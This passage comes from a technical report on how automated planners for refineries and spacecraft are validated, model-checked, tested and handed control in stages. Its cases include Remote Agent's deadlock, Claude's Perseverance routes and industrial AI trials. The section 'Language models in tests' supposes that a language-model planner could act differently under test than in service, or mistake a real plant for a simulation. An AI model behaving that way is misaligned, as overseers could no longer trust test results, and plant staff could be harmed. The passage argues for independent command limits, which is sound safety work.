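A planner may search through millions of sequences and use complicated shortcuts to save time, while a validator follows only one. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that a validator should therefore be simple enough for people to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes.

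Validators become more complicated when actions take time and overlap. Some conditions must hold when an action starts, some when it ends, and some throughout. When two changes happen at the same instant, neither may alter a fact the other depends on. Suppose that raising the feed in the example unit requires the third pump to be running, and a plan begins raising it at 10:00, exactly when the pump finishes starting up. The validator rejects the plan because the feed might rise a moment before the pump is running. Any delay between the two, however short, would satisfy this rule, so engineers who want to see a minute of steady flow first have to write that into the planning model.

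VAL implements such rules in C++, and Abdulaziz and Koller consider its code hard to inspect for bugs. Parts of PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language in which researchers write most of these problems, are also ambiguous, so two validators could give different results for the same plan. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote the rules for plans with timed actions in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validator follows them. Engineers then mainly have to trust the written rules and the small core of the proof checker.

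A validator also has to check numerical conditions to within a tolerance, because computers have limited precision, as Fox and Long acknowledge in *PDDL2.1* (2011), their definition of the timed version of the language. With a tolerance of 0.01 MW, a validator would accept a feed of 80,020 barrels a day with two pumps running, although this brings in 40.01 MW and the pumps can remove only 40. The excess is tiny, but the limit in the planning model should be stricter than the real one by more than the tolerance.

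A validator also can't confirm a planner's answer that no plan exists, because there is no plan to replay. On the example unit, a wrong answer of this kind could cause an unnecessary shutdown. For problems without timed actions, researchers have developed certificates of unsolvability, which a separate program can check. Abdulaziz and Koller list certificates for timed problems as future work.

### How safety limits enter a plant model

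Chemical engineers have worked since the 1970s on programs that write operating procedures, such as the steps for starting up a reactor. In *Operating procedure synthesis* (2002), Batres, Soutter and colleagues define the task as finding a sequence of operations that takes a plant from its initial state to a goal state without breaking any limit on the way. They cite Japanese statistics in which 46% of accidents at petrochemical plants between 1952 and 1990 happened during start-up, shutdown and other transitions.

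Such a program needs models of how the equipment is connected, how the chemicals behave and what each action does. It also needs a fourth model that sets out the finished procedure in a form that people and control systems can carry out.

In one example, a planner from 1987 has to start a heater, a compressor, a methane feed and a chlorine feed. The engineers give it three safety rules:

- Do not start the heater while the compressor is off.
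- Do not let chlorine and methane mix while the system is cold.
- Do not add methane to chlorine.

The planner starts the compressor, then the heater, then the methane and finally the chlorine. If the system counts as hot once the heater is on, only three of the 24 possible orders obey all the rules. If an engineer forgot the last rule, six orders would seem acceptable, and three of them would add methane to chlorine. A validator using the same incomplete rules would pass all six.

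The assumption about the heater could also cause an accident, because a real system takes time to warm up and the chlorine might arrive while the system is still cold. The condition for adding chlorine should be a measured temperature.

Engineers can write a limit as a condition on an action or as a state that the plant must never enter. If they only require the compressor to be on when the heater starts, the planner can still switch the compressor off a minute later. Forbidding the state in which the heater is on and the compressor is off rules out both starting the heater without the compressor and switching the compressor off while the heater is running. Batres and colleagues describe a planner called CEP that keeps a list of forbidden situations and repairs plans that would reach one, for example by adding a step to purge a pipe.

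Other limits are numerical. Whether a mixture of gases can burn depends on its proportions, so a rule that two gases must never mix may be stricter than necessary. In one study, a planner had to bring a vessel full of air to a target mixture of air, steam and propylene as quickly as possible without passing through the flammable range. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to experimental data to mark the edge of that range. The quickest route runs close to the edge, so a small error in the curve could let the mixture become flammable. Batres and colleagues note that engineers could add a safety margin.

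Some early planners produced wrong procedures even from correct rules. One had to reduce the pressure in a vessel and leave the vessel's bleed valve closed. If it worked on the valve goal first, it could propose a procedure that ended with the valve open. It did not check every finished procedure against its goals, so it could miss this error, which a validator would have caught.

Other planners missed safe procedures. In one example, a truck stands under an open gravel hopper and a second truck has to take its place. The safe procedure is to close the hopper, swap the trucks and open the hopper again. One planner chose its actions by comparing the starting state with the goal state. The hopper is open in both, so the planner's search never included closing it. A planner can therefore report "no procedure found" when a safe procedure exists.

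### Comparing the model with the equipment

A planning model can be free of contradictions and still not match the actual plant. According to Batres and colleagues, written procedures often become obsolete after a plant is modified, and staff then rely on their own experience. An autonomous planner has no such experience, so engineers have to update its model whenever the equipment changes.

On the example unit, they could measure how much heat the cooling water carries away during a week of steady running and divide that by the feed rate. A result of 0.62 MW per 1,000 barrels a day instead of the model's 0.5 would show that the model needs correcting. But a week with three pumps running is weak evidence about operation with two, because pumps that share a pipe may each deliver a different flow when one stops.

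A simulator can cover conditions that would be dangerous to create on the real unit, but it is also a model. If its designers took the figure of 0.5 from the same document as the planner's designers, the simulator's predictions will match the planner's and both will be wrong. For space robots, Wang and colleagues recommend a cycle of simulation, ground tests and flight. Engineers use the flight data to find the causes of any differences, then correct the system and test it again.

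### Exploring every order of events

The software that carries out a plan can fail even when the model is correct and the plan is valid. This software, called the executive, usually runs several tasks at once, and the computer switches between them. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. Each test run covers one of these orders, and the tester usually cannot control which.

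In model checking, engineers write a simplified description of the program and state a property that must always hold. Another program, the model checker, then examines every state the description can reach. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how their group at NASA used a model checker called SPIN on Remote Agent in April and May 1997, two years before the software flew on Deep Space 1. They examined part of the executive that prevented conflicts between tasks. A task that needed the camera on, for example, would lock that setting so that no other task could switch the camera off. If the setting changed anyway, every task that relied on it had to find out. The group wrote this requirement as

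□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took another week. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in 20 seconds at most.

The check revealed five errors. Four arose when tasks interleaved in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work. Remote Agent's programmers said other methods would probably have missed these errors.

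One of the errors was in a background task that looked for broken settings. After each round of checks, the task read a counter to see whether anything had changed in the meantime. If nothing had, it paused until the next change. But if a change came after the task read the counter and before it paused, the task missed the change and paused anyway. The group recommended putting the counter check and the pause in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

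The group had simplified the code by hand, without proving that the simplification preserved every error. The five errors were all present in the real code, but the simplified model could have omitted others. Some simplification is unavoidable, because a counter that can grow forever gives the checker an endless number of states. If the program only compares two counters, engineers can replace them with a single value that records whether they are equal. NASA later built a tool that makes such replacements automatically and checks that they are sound.

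### How Remote Agent's own team tested it

The team that built Remote Agent relied mainly on conventional testing. Nayak and colleagues explain that the most realistic testbeds were in such demand that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore started from two planned scenarios, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days, and varied the goals, timing and faults.

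They ran hundreds of these variations on simple simulators, the fastest of which ran at seven times real speed. They then ran the six most likely and most serious fault scenarios on a more realistic testbed, and used the testbeds with real flight hardware mainly to test normal operation. Nayak and colleagues report that the simple simulators exposed more than 800 bugs in six months. Havelund and colleagues report far fewer, 100 to 200 in 18 months, so the two papers probably use different counting methods.

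To test the planner, the team chose cases so that every pair of parameter values appeared together at least once. These tests found most of the planner's reported problems, but could not reliably expose some failures that depended on three values at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn. For these tests, the team also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. In most of the problems that appeared late, the planner ran out of time before it found a plan.

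In March 1999, new restrictions from the mission forced the team to compress the experiment into two days. It was too late to repeat all the tests, so they identified the 25 times when the structure of a new plan would change and wrote 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

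By then, fixing a bug could be riskier than leaving it in, because each fix changed software that had already passed its tests. A review board considered 66 changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. The team tried to design the flight scenario so that the remaining bugs would not occur.

### The deadlock in flight

A signal at 11:04 a.m. in California on Monday 17 May 1999 confirmed that Remote Agent had taken control of Deep Space 1. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it had failed to switch off the ion engine as planned. Its executive was stuck, but the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The team collected what information they could and stopped the experiment, having met about 70% of its objectives.

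They found the cause that afternoon. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for the other, which programmers call a deadlock. It came about like this:

1. The first task read a counter and found no new event.
2. Before it went to sleep, the second task signalled an event.
3. The first task went to sleep anyway and missed the signal.
4. The second task waited for a reply that the first could send only after waking up.

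This is a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order. SPIN had found the same mistake two years earlier in the background task, a different part of the code.

The deadlock had never appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. But if a failure occurs at random at a constant rate, 300 hours without one show, with 95% confidence, only that it happens less than about once every 100 hours. At that rate, a two-day run would have a 38% chance of failing. The team had also run the same code thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, but the order of events depends on the computer's exact timing, which can differ in flight.

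The spacecraft was in no danger, partly because a single command from the ground or its own fault protection could switch off Remote Agent. A stuck executive on the example unit would be more serious because it would leave the feed at 100,000 barrels a day after a pump failure.

### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The team quickly wrote a patch and a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. They also thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again within six hours, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did.

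The managers' decision was sensible, because the known fault had occurred once in over 300 hours and was survivable, while a hurried change to the executive might have introduced an unknown one.

Remote Agent ran again on Friday and met its remaining objectives, despite another unexpected problem. A piece of supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up. After that, its record of the spacecraft's state was wrong, but the error turned out to be harmless.

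That same Friday, Havelund's group received the executive's source code and set out to find the error over the weekend. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of those lines without knowing which part their colleagues suspected, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock.

The exercise shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected error. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the error before the flight, because they already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some of them also recognised the pattern from 1997.

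The 1997 check missed the error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. The group that ran it was evaluating the method and was not responsible for verifying Remote Agent. Engineers have to repeat a model check when the code changes, and when they find an error, they should search the rest of the program for the same pattern. Reading the new code for a task that checks a condition and then sleeps would have taken far less than 12 weeks.

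### Claude's routes for Perseverance

When the planner is a language model, engineers can't inspect its rules or explore all its states, so they depend more on checking each plan. The Perseverance rover, operated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes that Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then laid out a path with waypoints.

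Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's own command language. Before sending the commands to Mars, JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says it did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

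Engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The engineers had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen, and these showed the ripples more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can end a mission, and the earlier rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

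The number of variables does not measure the simulation's accuracy. If the simulated ground were firmer than the real ground, the predicted wheel slip, motor power and position would all be wrong. The only correction that Anthropic describes in detail came from people who had better pictures.

Perseverance also steers itself around obstacles between waypoints, so the engineers could not approve its exact path in advance. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool that drivers use to see why the rover chose one path over others.

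Both drives succeeded, but two successes are little evidence of how often such routes would fail, and both drives tested Claude's routes only after engineers had corrected them. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes. That saving should come from drawing the routes, and the time spent reviewing them should stay the same.

### Valid plans with the wrong meaning

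An operator's instruction can also change meaning when a language model translates it for a planner. Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) studied this in *OrbitTAMP* with a system that plans how one spacecraft should move around another. An operator might ask for the spacecraft to approach the target slowly, circle it for two orbits and then move 50 metres away. The language model enters what the operator specified into a structured form and leaves the rest blank. Conventional software fills the blanks with permitted manoeuvres and calculates a trajectory that obeys the laws of motion and keeps a safe distance.

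The researchers generated 300 commands from completed forms, so they knew the right answer for each. They then measured how often a language model recovered the whole form exactly from its command. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did so for 75% of the first 100 commands.

The model was also given feedback from a verifier, a program that checks that the form is complete and correctly structured, that the manoeuvres can follow one another, and that certain movements match the waypoints in the form. If the verifier finds a problem, it returns the form with an explanation. With up to two revisions, exact recovery rose from 75% to 88%. Allowing up to five brought no further gain, because most of the remaining errors were valid forms that meant something different from the command. For example, if the operator asks for two orbits and the form specifies one, the verifier accepts the form because both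 numbers are allowed.

The 88% may be optimistic because the researchers used the same 100 commands to develop the model's instructions. They did not test revision on the other 200. A much larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered 98% of the forms in each set of 100 commands.

Producing several interpretations did not help much either. When the small model generated three or five forms and then chose one, the right form was among the candidates more often, but its final choice was correct no more often than before.

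A flyable trajectory is also poor evidence that the system interpreted the command correctly. In one test, the researchers replaced the language model with a rule-based program and gave it commands in a terse radio style that its rules were not written to handle. The system produced trajectories for 85 of the 100 commands, but only 60 of them carried out the command. The other 25 did not, even though they satisfied the laws of motion and the safety limits.

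An operator can catch some of these errors before the plan runs. Software could turn the completed form back into a sentence using fixed wording, such as "circle the target for 1 orbit", and ask the operator to confirm it. The language model should not write that sentence, because it might repeat what the operator said instead of what the form contains.

### Errors that the validator shares

In research on language-model planners, VAL can catch a model's mistakes because researchers give it a separate reference description of the problem that they treat as correct. A refinery has no such reference, and the best available description, written by engineers, may contain the same mistake as the planner's. Proving that the validator follows its rules does not help if a rule is missing.

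The planning model can be inexact as long as every plan it allows is safe on the real equipment. Engineers can therefore make the model stricter than reality wherever they are unsure. For example, the ceiling of 72,000 barrels a day with two pumps leaves a margin for errors in the feed meter. But too many margins can rule out a useful fallback and leave shutdown as the only valid plan.

It also helps if different people write the validator's limits, working from the hazard analysis and the equipment's records. EO-1's engineers generated checks from the planner's own constraints, so those checks lacked this independence. Even separate teams can make the same mistake if they use the same outdated data sheet.

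Comparing a plan's predictions with measurements can expose some of these shared errors. Suppose a plan runs the example unit at 90,000 barrels a day with three pumps and predicts 45 MW of heat. If the cooling water carries away 56 MW, the planning model is wrong, even though every plan has passed validation. The unit can still remove 60 MW, so the engineers have time to correct the model before a pump fails.

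## Testing the whole system and handing over control in stages

A planner, its executive and the equipment can each pass their own checks and still fail when they run together, so engineers also test the whole system, first in simulation and then in operation. These tests rarely last long enough to show that dangerous failures are uncommon enough for a refinery or a spacecraft. This is the main reason to hand over control gradually and keep a way to take it back.

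### How many hours a test needs

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt reaches about 3. A test without failures therefore has to last about

t = 3/r hours

to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below r.

Remote Agent's 300 hours of tests without a deadlock could therefore support only a claim of no more than one deadlock per 100 hours. Supporting a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, or 34 years. That rate is the lowest that IEC 61511 lets analysts assume for an ordinary control system, so no realistic trial on a single refinery unit could confirm that its planner achieves it. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7/r, or 54 years. In practice, engineers would fix the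 fault, and the new version of the software would start with no test hours.

The formula also assumes that the software does not change, that someone notices every failure, and that the test includes the same mix of conditions as later operation. A planner tested only in summer might fail in the first frost, no matter how many hours it had run.

Ten copies of a simulator running at eight times real speed would get through the 300,000 hours in about five months. But 300,000 hours is only about 34 years of operation, so if a cooling pump on the example unit fails once in ten years, the simulations would include only three or four pump failures. To test how the planner responds to a failed pump, engineers have to cause the failure on purpose many times. If the planner responds correctly to 299 simulated failures in a row, they can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. The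 299 failures should differ in feed rate, type of crude and timing, because repeating one case 299 times tests only that case.

### Design choices that made Perseverance's planner easier to test

NASA's JPL has published an unusually full account of how it tested the onboard planner on the Perseverance rover. Earlier Mars rovers followed a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period, so staff had to allow generous margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities under-ran by 28% on average. Perseverance's planner can start activities earlier or later, and it decides when the rover sleeps and when it heats its motors and instruments. A mistake could therefore drain the battery or leave a motor too cold to use safely.

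The planner places activities in order of priority. Its running time is easier to predict because it never goes back to move one. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how the team wrote a formula for the amount of computation a given number of activities would need. Partly because of this analysis, they replaced a search procedure in the heating calculation with a table, which takes a fixed time to use. They then proved that the planner always finishes by showing that every part of the algorithm works through a limited amount of input. The design aims for scheduling runs of less than 30 seconds, with an upper estimate of 60 seconds.

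The proof shows that the planner won't search forever while the rover waits, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished schedule is good.

The team also rejected some improvements because of the testing they would need. While the planner computes a new schedule, it cannot add activities that start in the next few moments, because their start times might pass before it finishes. This waiting period is fixed. Adapting it to the predicted running time would have wasted less of the day, but Reich and Chien report that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists features in the flight software that the mission has never switched on, including one that adjusts the schedule to the amount of data collected.

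### Why scenario tests were not enough

Engineers tested the planning software on the satellites EO-1 and IPEX mainly with scenarios that varied the timing and other parameters of an expected day's work. Reich and Chien argue that this was not enough for Perseverance, because the rover is more complicated, conditions on Mars vary more than those in orbit, and a rover's activities are less predictable. Perseverance's planner makes a new schedule about 16 times in a Martian day, and as many as 55 times on some days. Even if each of 16 revisions could turn out in only two ways, there would be 65,536 possible days.

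The team therefore tested mainly one capability at a time, such as heating, waking up, or working with the rover's fault protection. Parjan and Gaines describe tests of the rules that make one activity wait for another. In one case, activities A, B, C and D formed a chain, and B ran so long that no time was left for C. If D had to wait for C to finish, the rover lost D too. If D could start once C had either finished or dropped out of the schedule, D still ran. Operators need both rules because some activities make sense only if the previous one has finished, while others are worth doing anyway.

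Another test made an activity depend on one that did not exist in the plan. The planner had to treat the condition as unmet, even if the condition was "X is not scheduled", which is literally true when X does not exist. With this rule, a mistyped name blocks an activity instead of allowing it.

The team used four test systems, and moved to the slower and more realistic ones only when a test needed them.

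| Test system | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation test set | All the flight software | Most of the official tests |
| Mission system testbed | The flight software and the flight computer | Tests that depend on the computer's speed or its links to hardware |
| Vehicle system testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, taking pictures and full rehearsals |

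The workstation test set ran six to eight times faster than real time, and engineers could run several copies at once. Even tests with the rover on Earth are imperfect, because it drives in Earth's gravity and air.

The Mars 2020 mission had hoped to start using the planner within 90 days of landing in February 2021. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project paused in April 2020 and resumed in May 2022. The delay let testers convert plans from about 500 Martian days into the planner's format and run them with real temperatures, durations and battery levels. Because they had this data, they dropped a planned series of tests with random variations, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. The real plans showed what ordinary days were like, but staff had written them for fixed times, so they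 probably gave the planner fewer choices than it would later have.

Testing the whole system also exposed a wrong requirement, because plans for several days needed more activities than the team had expected. The team had to bring forward to the first release a feature it had postponed to the second. This feature lets an operator give the planner up to 100 activities, of which the planner considers only some at a time.

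Reich and Chien report 182 completed test cases and 139 requirements and guidelines passed. Testing produced 59 problem reports, about one for every three cases, and six more anomalies appeared in flight. The ratio suggests that the tests were good at finding errors, but they missed some. The counts can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the team chose many of the cases to provoke problems. Parjan and Gaines, who cover only the first release, give 154 requirements and 57 anomalies, so the two sources must count requirements differently.

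### The first thirty minutes on Mars

Between May and July 2023, the team gave the planner control of the real rover three times:

1. For about 30 minutes, it scheduled dummy activities that moved nothing. It started some early or late and cut off those that ran too long.
2. It also handled radio contacts, sleep, waking up and heating, still with dummy activities.
3. It ran the rover for a whole Martian day of real scientific and engineering work.

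Waldram explains that most of the earlier tests ran on software simulators, and that these trials checked that the simulated results applied to the real machine. In August, staff rehearsed with the rover on Earth, using normal shifts, tools and procedures. They fully met every objective for the rover's activities except maintaining heating while one plan handed over to the next.

The planner took over regular operations on 5 October 2023. In the first phase, it had to keep activities in the operators' chosen order, and could only shift them in time and let the rover sleep in the gaps. By May 2024, it could also reorder activities within set limits, extend drives and add optional activities. Waldram acknowledges that the first phase's rules were too tight for the team to get the planner's full benefit. Once operators trusted the planner, lifting those rules became the team's highest priority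 after critical fixes.

The mission also wrote down beforehand what would make it return to the old method. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria, which include planning shifts that run too long for several days in a row, a gap in the simulator's checking of commands, and too many workarounds for staff to manage. The team was most cautious about heating, where any odd behaviour would probably have been enough to trigger the return. Setting criteria in advance makes it harder for a team to explain away problems after years of work on a system.

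Staff still simulate each plan before sending it. Hazelrig and colleagues write that they first meant to simulate the many ways a day could unfold and remove the bad outcomes, but now simulate the most likely course and react to real problems. They argue that the limits on timing, order and simultaneous activities leave few important variations, and that the rover's fault protection covers much of the rest. This saves a lot of work every day, but an unusual order of events may not be tested until it happens on Mars.

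### Two years in control

According to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025, including 11,864 activities and 10,688 rounds of scheduling. In the abstract of an October 2026 talk, Chien reports more than 400 plans and more than 700 Martian days by December 2025. As of September 2025, no anomaly had forced a return to the old method. The mission still uses the old method for software updates, in safe mode, and when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

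The 656 Martian days are about 16,200 hours. No failure in that time forced a return to the old method. If only such failures count, the record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 5,400 hours, or 1.6 a year. Scheduling rounds may be a fairer measure than hours because the rover sleeps for much of the day. They support a rate below 1 in 3,600 rounds. This is a long record for a planner in space, but it is far too short to support a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours. The figures come from the laboratory that built the planner.

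On Martian days 942 and 947, the rover failed to collect a rock sample. Moffi and colleagues report that the planner switched the rover off after each failure, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The rover could then try again the next day instead of spending it recharging. These are only two cases, but both were unstaged faults on a working rover.

By early 2025, staff had filed 25 anomaly reports about the new planning system as a whole, out of 159 for the mission. Waldram describes six that involved failed activities, probably the same six that Reich and Chien count. He attributes one and a half to the planner's own software, three and a half to heating, and one to a process on the ground, using halves where causes were shared. In one case, staff started a plan by an unusual radio route, which exposed a flaw that made the planner reject the plan.

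Heating had also caused several of the serious problems in testing. For each plan, staff prepare heating data with new scripts and must review some of the results by hand, which leaves room for mistakes. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the mission still uses three power models that it has not reconciled. A planner's estimate of the remaining energy can then differ from its operators' estimate, even if all the software works as designed.

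Some testing must be repeated after a software update, and the Perseverance mission has a sensible way to limit the risk. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, describes an update to the rover's driving software, which is separate from the planner. Engineers had removed wheel motors from the test rover on Earth for endurance tests, so they could not finish testing the update in time. They completed the tests for every change they could not switch off, and installed the update in August 2025 with the other new features disabled. Each of those features stays off until it has passed its tests.

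### ENEOS's three steps

Industrial companies have published much less about their tests, and nearly all of it comes from the firms that sell or use the systems. The refiner ENEOS and the developer Preferred Networks first tested their AI system on a unit that extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes a two-day trial there. Its *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023) reports that the system began running the unit continuously in January 2023, after repeated tests. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the system took over a crude distillation unit a year later.

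| Step | Unit | Key factors monitored | Valves adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day trial, announced December 2021 | Butadiene extraction | 25 | 12 |
| Continuous, from January 2023 | Butadiene extraction | 13 | 9 |
| Continuous, from January 2024 | Crude distillation | 24 | 13 |

The AI system controlled fewer valves on the butadiene unit in continuous operation than in the trial. Preferred Networks doesn't explain why. The companies may have kept the system in control of only the valves where the trial had gone well, which would be a cautious way to move to continuous use.

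The company says the distillation unit stays more stable than under manual control, even when the refinery switches to a different crude oil. Switching crudes is a useful test because it changes how much heat the unit has to remove, but operators know about a switch in advance, which they don't with a pump failure. None of the three announcements reports how the AI system behaved when a sensor or pump failed.

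### Yokogawa's column and the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, tested a different AI system on a butadiene distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, then owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The system is a policy trained by trial and error on a simulator, and it adjusts two valves. Operators used to set these valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not cope with changes in the weather.

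Yokogawa (2022) describes the checks before the handover. The companies first compared the policy's choices with records of past operation, including periods when the plant had problems. They then gave the policy live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Before direct control began, they confirmed that the plant's existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, would still work, and they planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

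Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators at first typed the policy's valve settings into the control system themselves. This stage shows how the column responds to the policy's settings while a person can still refuse each one. Old records show only how the column responded to what operators did, so they can't show what would have happened with a different setting.

The policy then controlled the column directly for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. During the run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it. The plant's staff say they can switch it off and return to normal control whenever something goes wrong.

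After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and that "no problems were observed", although outside temperatures varied by about 40°C.

Yokogawa's two accounts of the shutdown are hard to reconcile. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after changes to the plant, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later account says a new version of the model started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different changes, but if the model was new, its failure-free hours should be counted from April and not added to the first 840 hours.

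At Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa used several cooperating policies of the same kind to control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* describes three phases that each brought more of the process under AI control, but gives no criteria for moving from one phase to the next. Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them through the existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in place. The companies report savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the acidic gases, and about 5% in electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

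Each trial can support only a modest claim about reliability, even if no serious failure occurred.

| Trial | Hours | Failure rate it can support | Behaviour under equipment faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS, two days | 48 | Below 1 in 16 hours | Not reported |
| Yokogawa, 35 days | 840 | Below 1 in 280 hours | Not reported |
| Yokogawa, almost a year | Up to 8,800 | Below 1 in 2,900 hours | Not reported |
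| Perseverance, 656 Martian days | 16,200 | Below 1 in 5,400 hours | Some cases reported |

The missing results on faults are a bigger gap than the short running times. If a pump fails once in ten years, as on the example unit, a 35-day trial has about a 1% chance of including a pump failure, and a full year has less than 10%. A year of smooth running is therefore good evidence that a policy can save steam and handle the weather, but very weak evidence about how it would handle a failed pump. Yokogawa checked what its policy would have done during past problems at Yokkaichi, and publishing those results would be more informative than another year of smooth running.

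### Language models in tests

A test of the whole system has to include the time the planner takes to answer. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tested a language-model planner for robots at a simulated lunar outpost and stopped the mission clock while the model was working. This kept the computer's speed from affecting the results, which makes sense when comparing planning methods. But a typical call took 16 seconds, and the calls in a typical run totaled between 11 and 18 minutes, depending on the replanning rule. If a pump fails while the example unit is running at full rate, the feed cut has to begin within three minutes, which is enough time for about 11 such calls. A planner that needed 20 calls would miss that deadline, but with the clock stopped it would appear to respond immediately.

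A language model could also behave differently in tests than in service if its input differs, for example because a simulated plant's readings are unusually tidy. It could mistake a real plant for a simulated one and give commands that would be harmless only in a simulation. Engineers can make tests as similar to service as possible by using live plant data, and they should never tell a planner with access to real valves that it is in a simulation. Separate software still needs to limit the planner's commands, so that the limits apply whatever the model infers about its situation.

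### Stages for the example unit

The refinery could hand over the example unit in five stages.

| Stage | Who changes the feed | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The planner, on a simulated unit | Correct responses to 299 varied pump failures, and to failed meters |
| Live data only | Operators, without using the planner's proposals | Three months of proposals within every limit |
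| Proposals entered by hand | Operators, who can refuse each change | Three months in which they refuse none for safety reasons |
| Narrow range | The planner, from 65,000 to 75,000 barrels a day | Successful tests with a pump stopped on purpose |
| Full authority | The planner, within the limits from the hazard analysis | |

The three-month periods are long enough to show operators how the planner usually behaves and to reveal common mistakes, but too short to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. Three months is about 2,200 hours, which is only enough to support a claimed rate of one dangerous mistake per 730 hours. The safety instrumented system and the relief valve therefore have to stay in service at every stage, with no reduction in their testing.

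The narrow range lets engineers try a real pump failure safely. At 70,000 barrels a day, the column takes in 35 MW of heat and two pumps can remove 40 MW, so an operator can stop the third pump without overheating anything. If engineers temporarily lower the two-pump ceiling to 60,000 barrels a day, the software has to cut the feed when the pump stops. They can then use the real meters, valves and computers to measure how long the software takes to detect the stopped pump and begin the cut, which has to be under three minutes. Because one quick response may be luck, engineers should repeat the test with different pumps and at different points in the planner's cycle.

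After some changes, the planner should go back one or more stages. The lighter crude brings in 0.62 MW per 1,000 barrels a day, so if the refinery switches to it, the same 70,000 barrels a day would bring in 43 MW, and stopping a pump would no longer be safe. Engineers would have to update the planning model, repeat the simulated failures and lower the feed to below 64,000 barrels a day before trying the pump test again.

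## Keeping operators able to take over

Once the example unit's planner has full authority, the operator's job is mostly to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. The operator's ability to take over depends on how fast the process moves, what the screens show, and how recently the operator last ran the unit by hand.

### Time to notice, understand and act

Suppose an operator of the example unit needs one minute to notice a problem, two to work out the cause and one to start cutting the feed. If a cooling pump fails while the unit is running at full rate, the cut has to begin within three minutes. This operator begins after four, and the pressure peaks at 1.2 bar above normal, past the limit of 1 bar. Software therefore has to make this cut, however skilled the operator is.

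| Event | Time available | Can an operator who needs four minutes prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A pump fails at full rate | 3 minutes | No |
| The refinery switches to the lighter crude and nobody updates the planning model | About 25 minutes | Yes |
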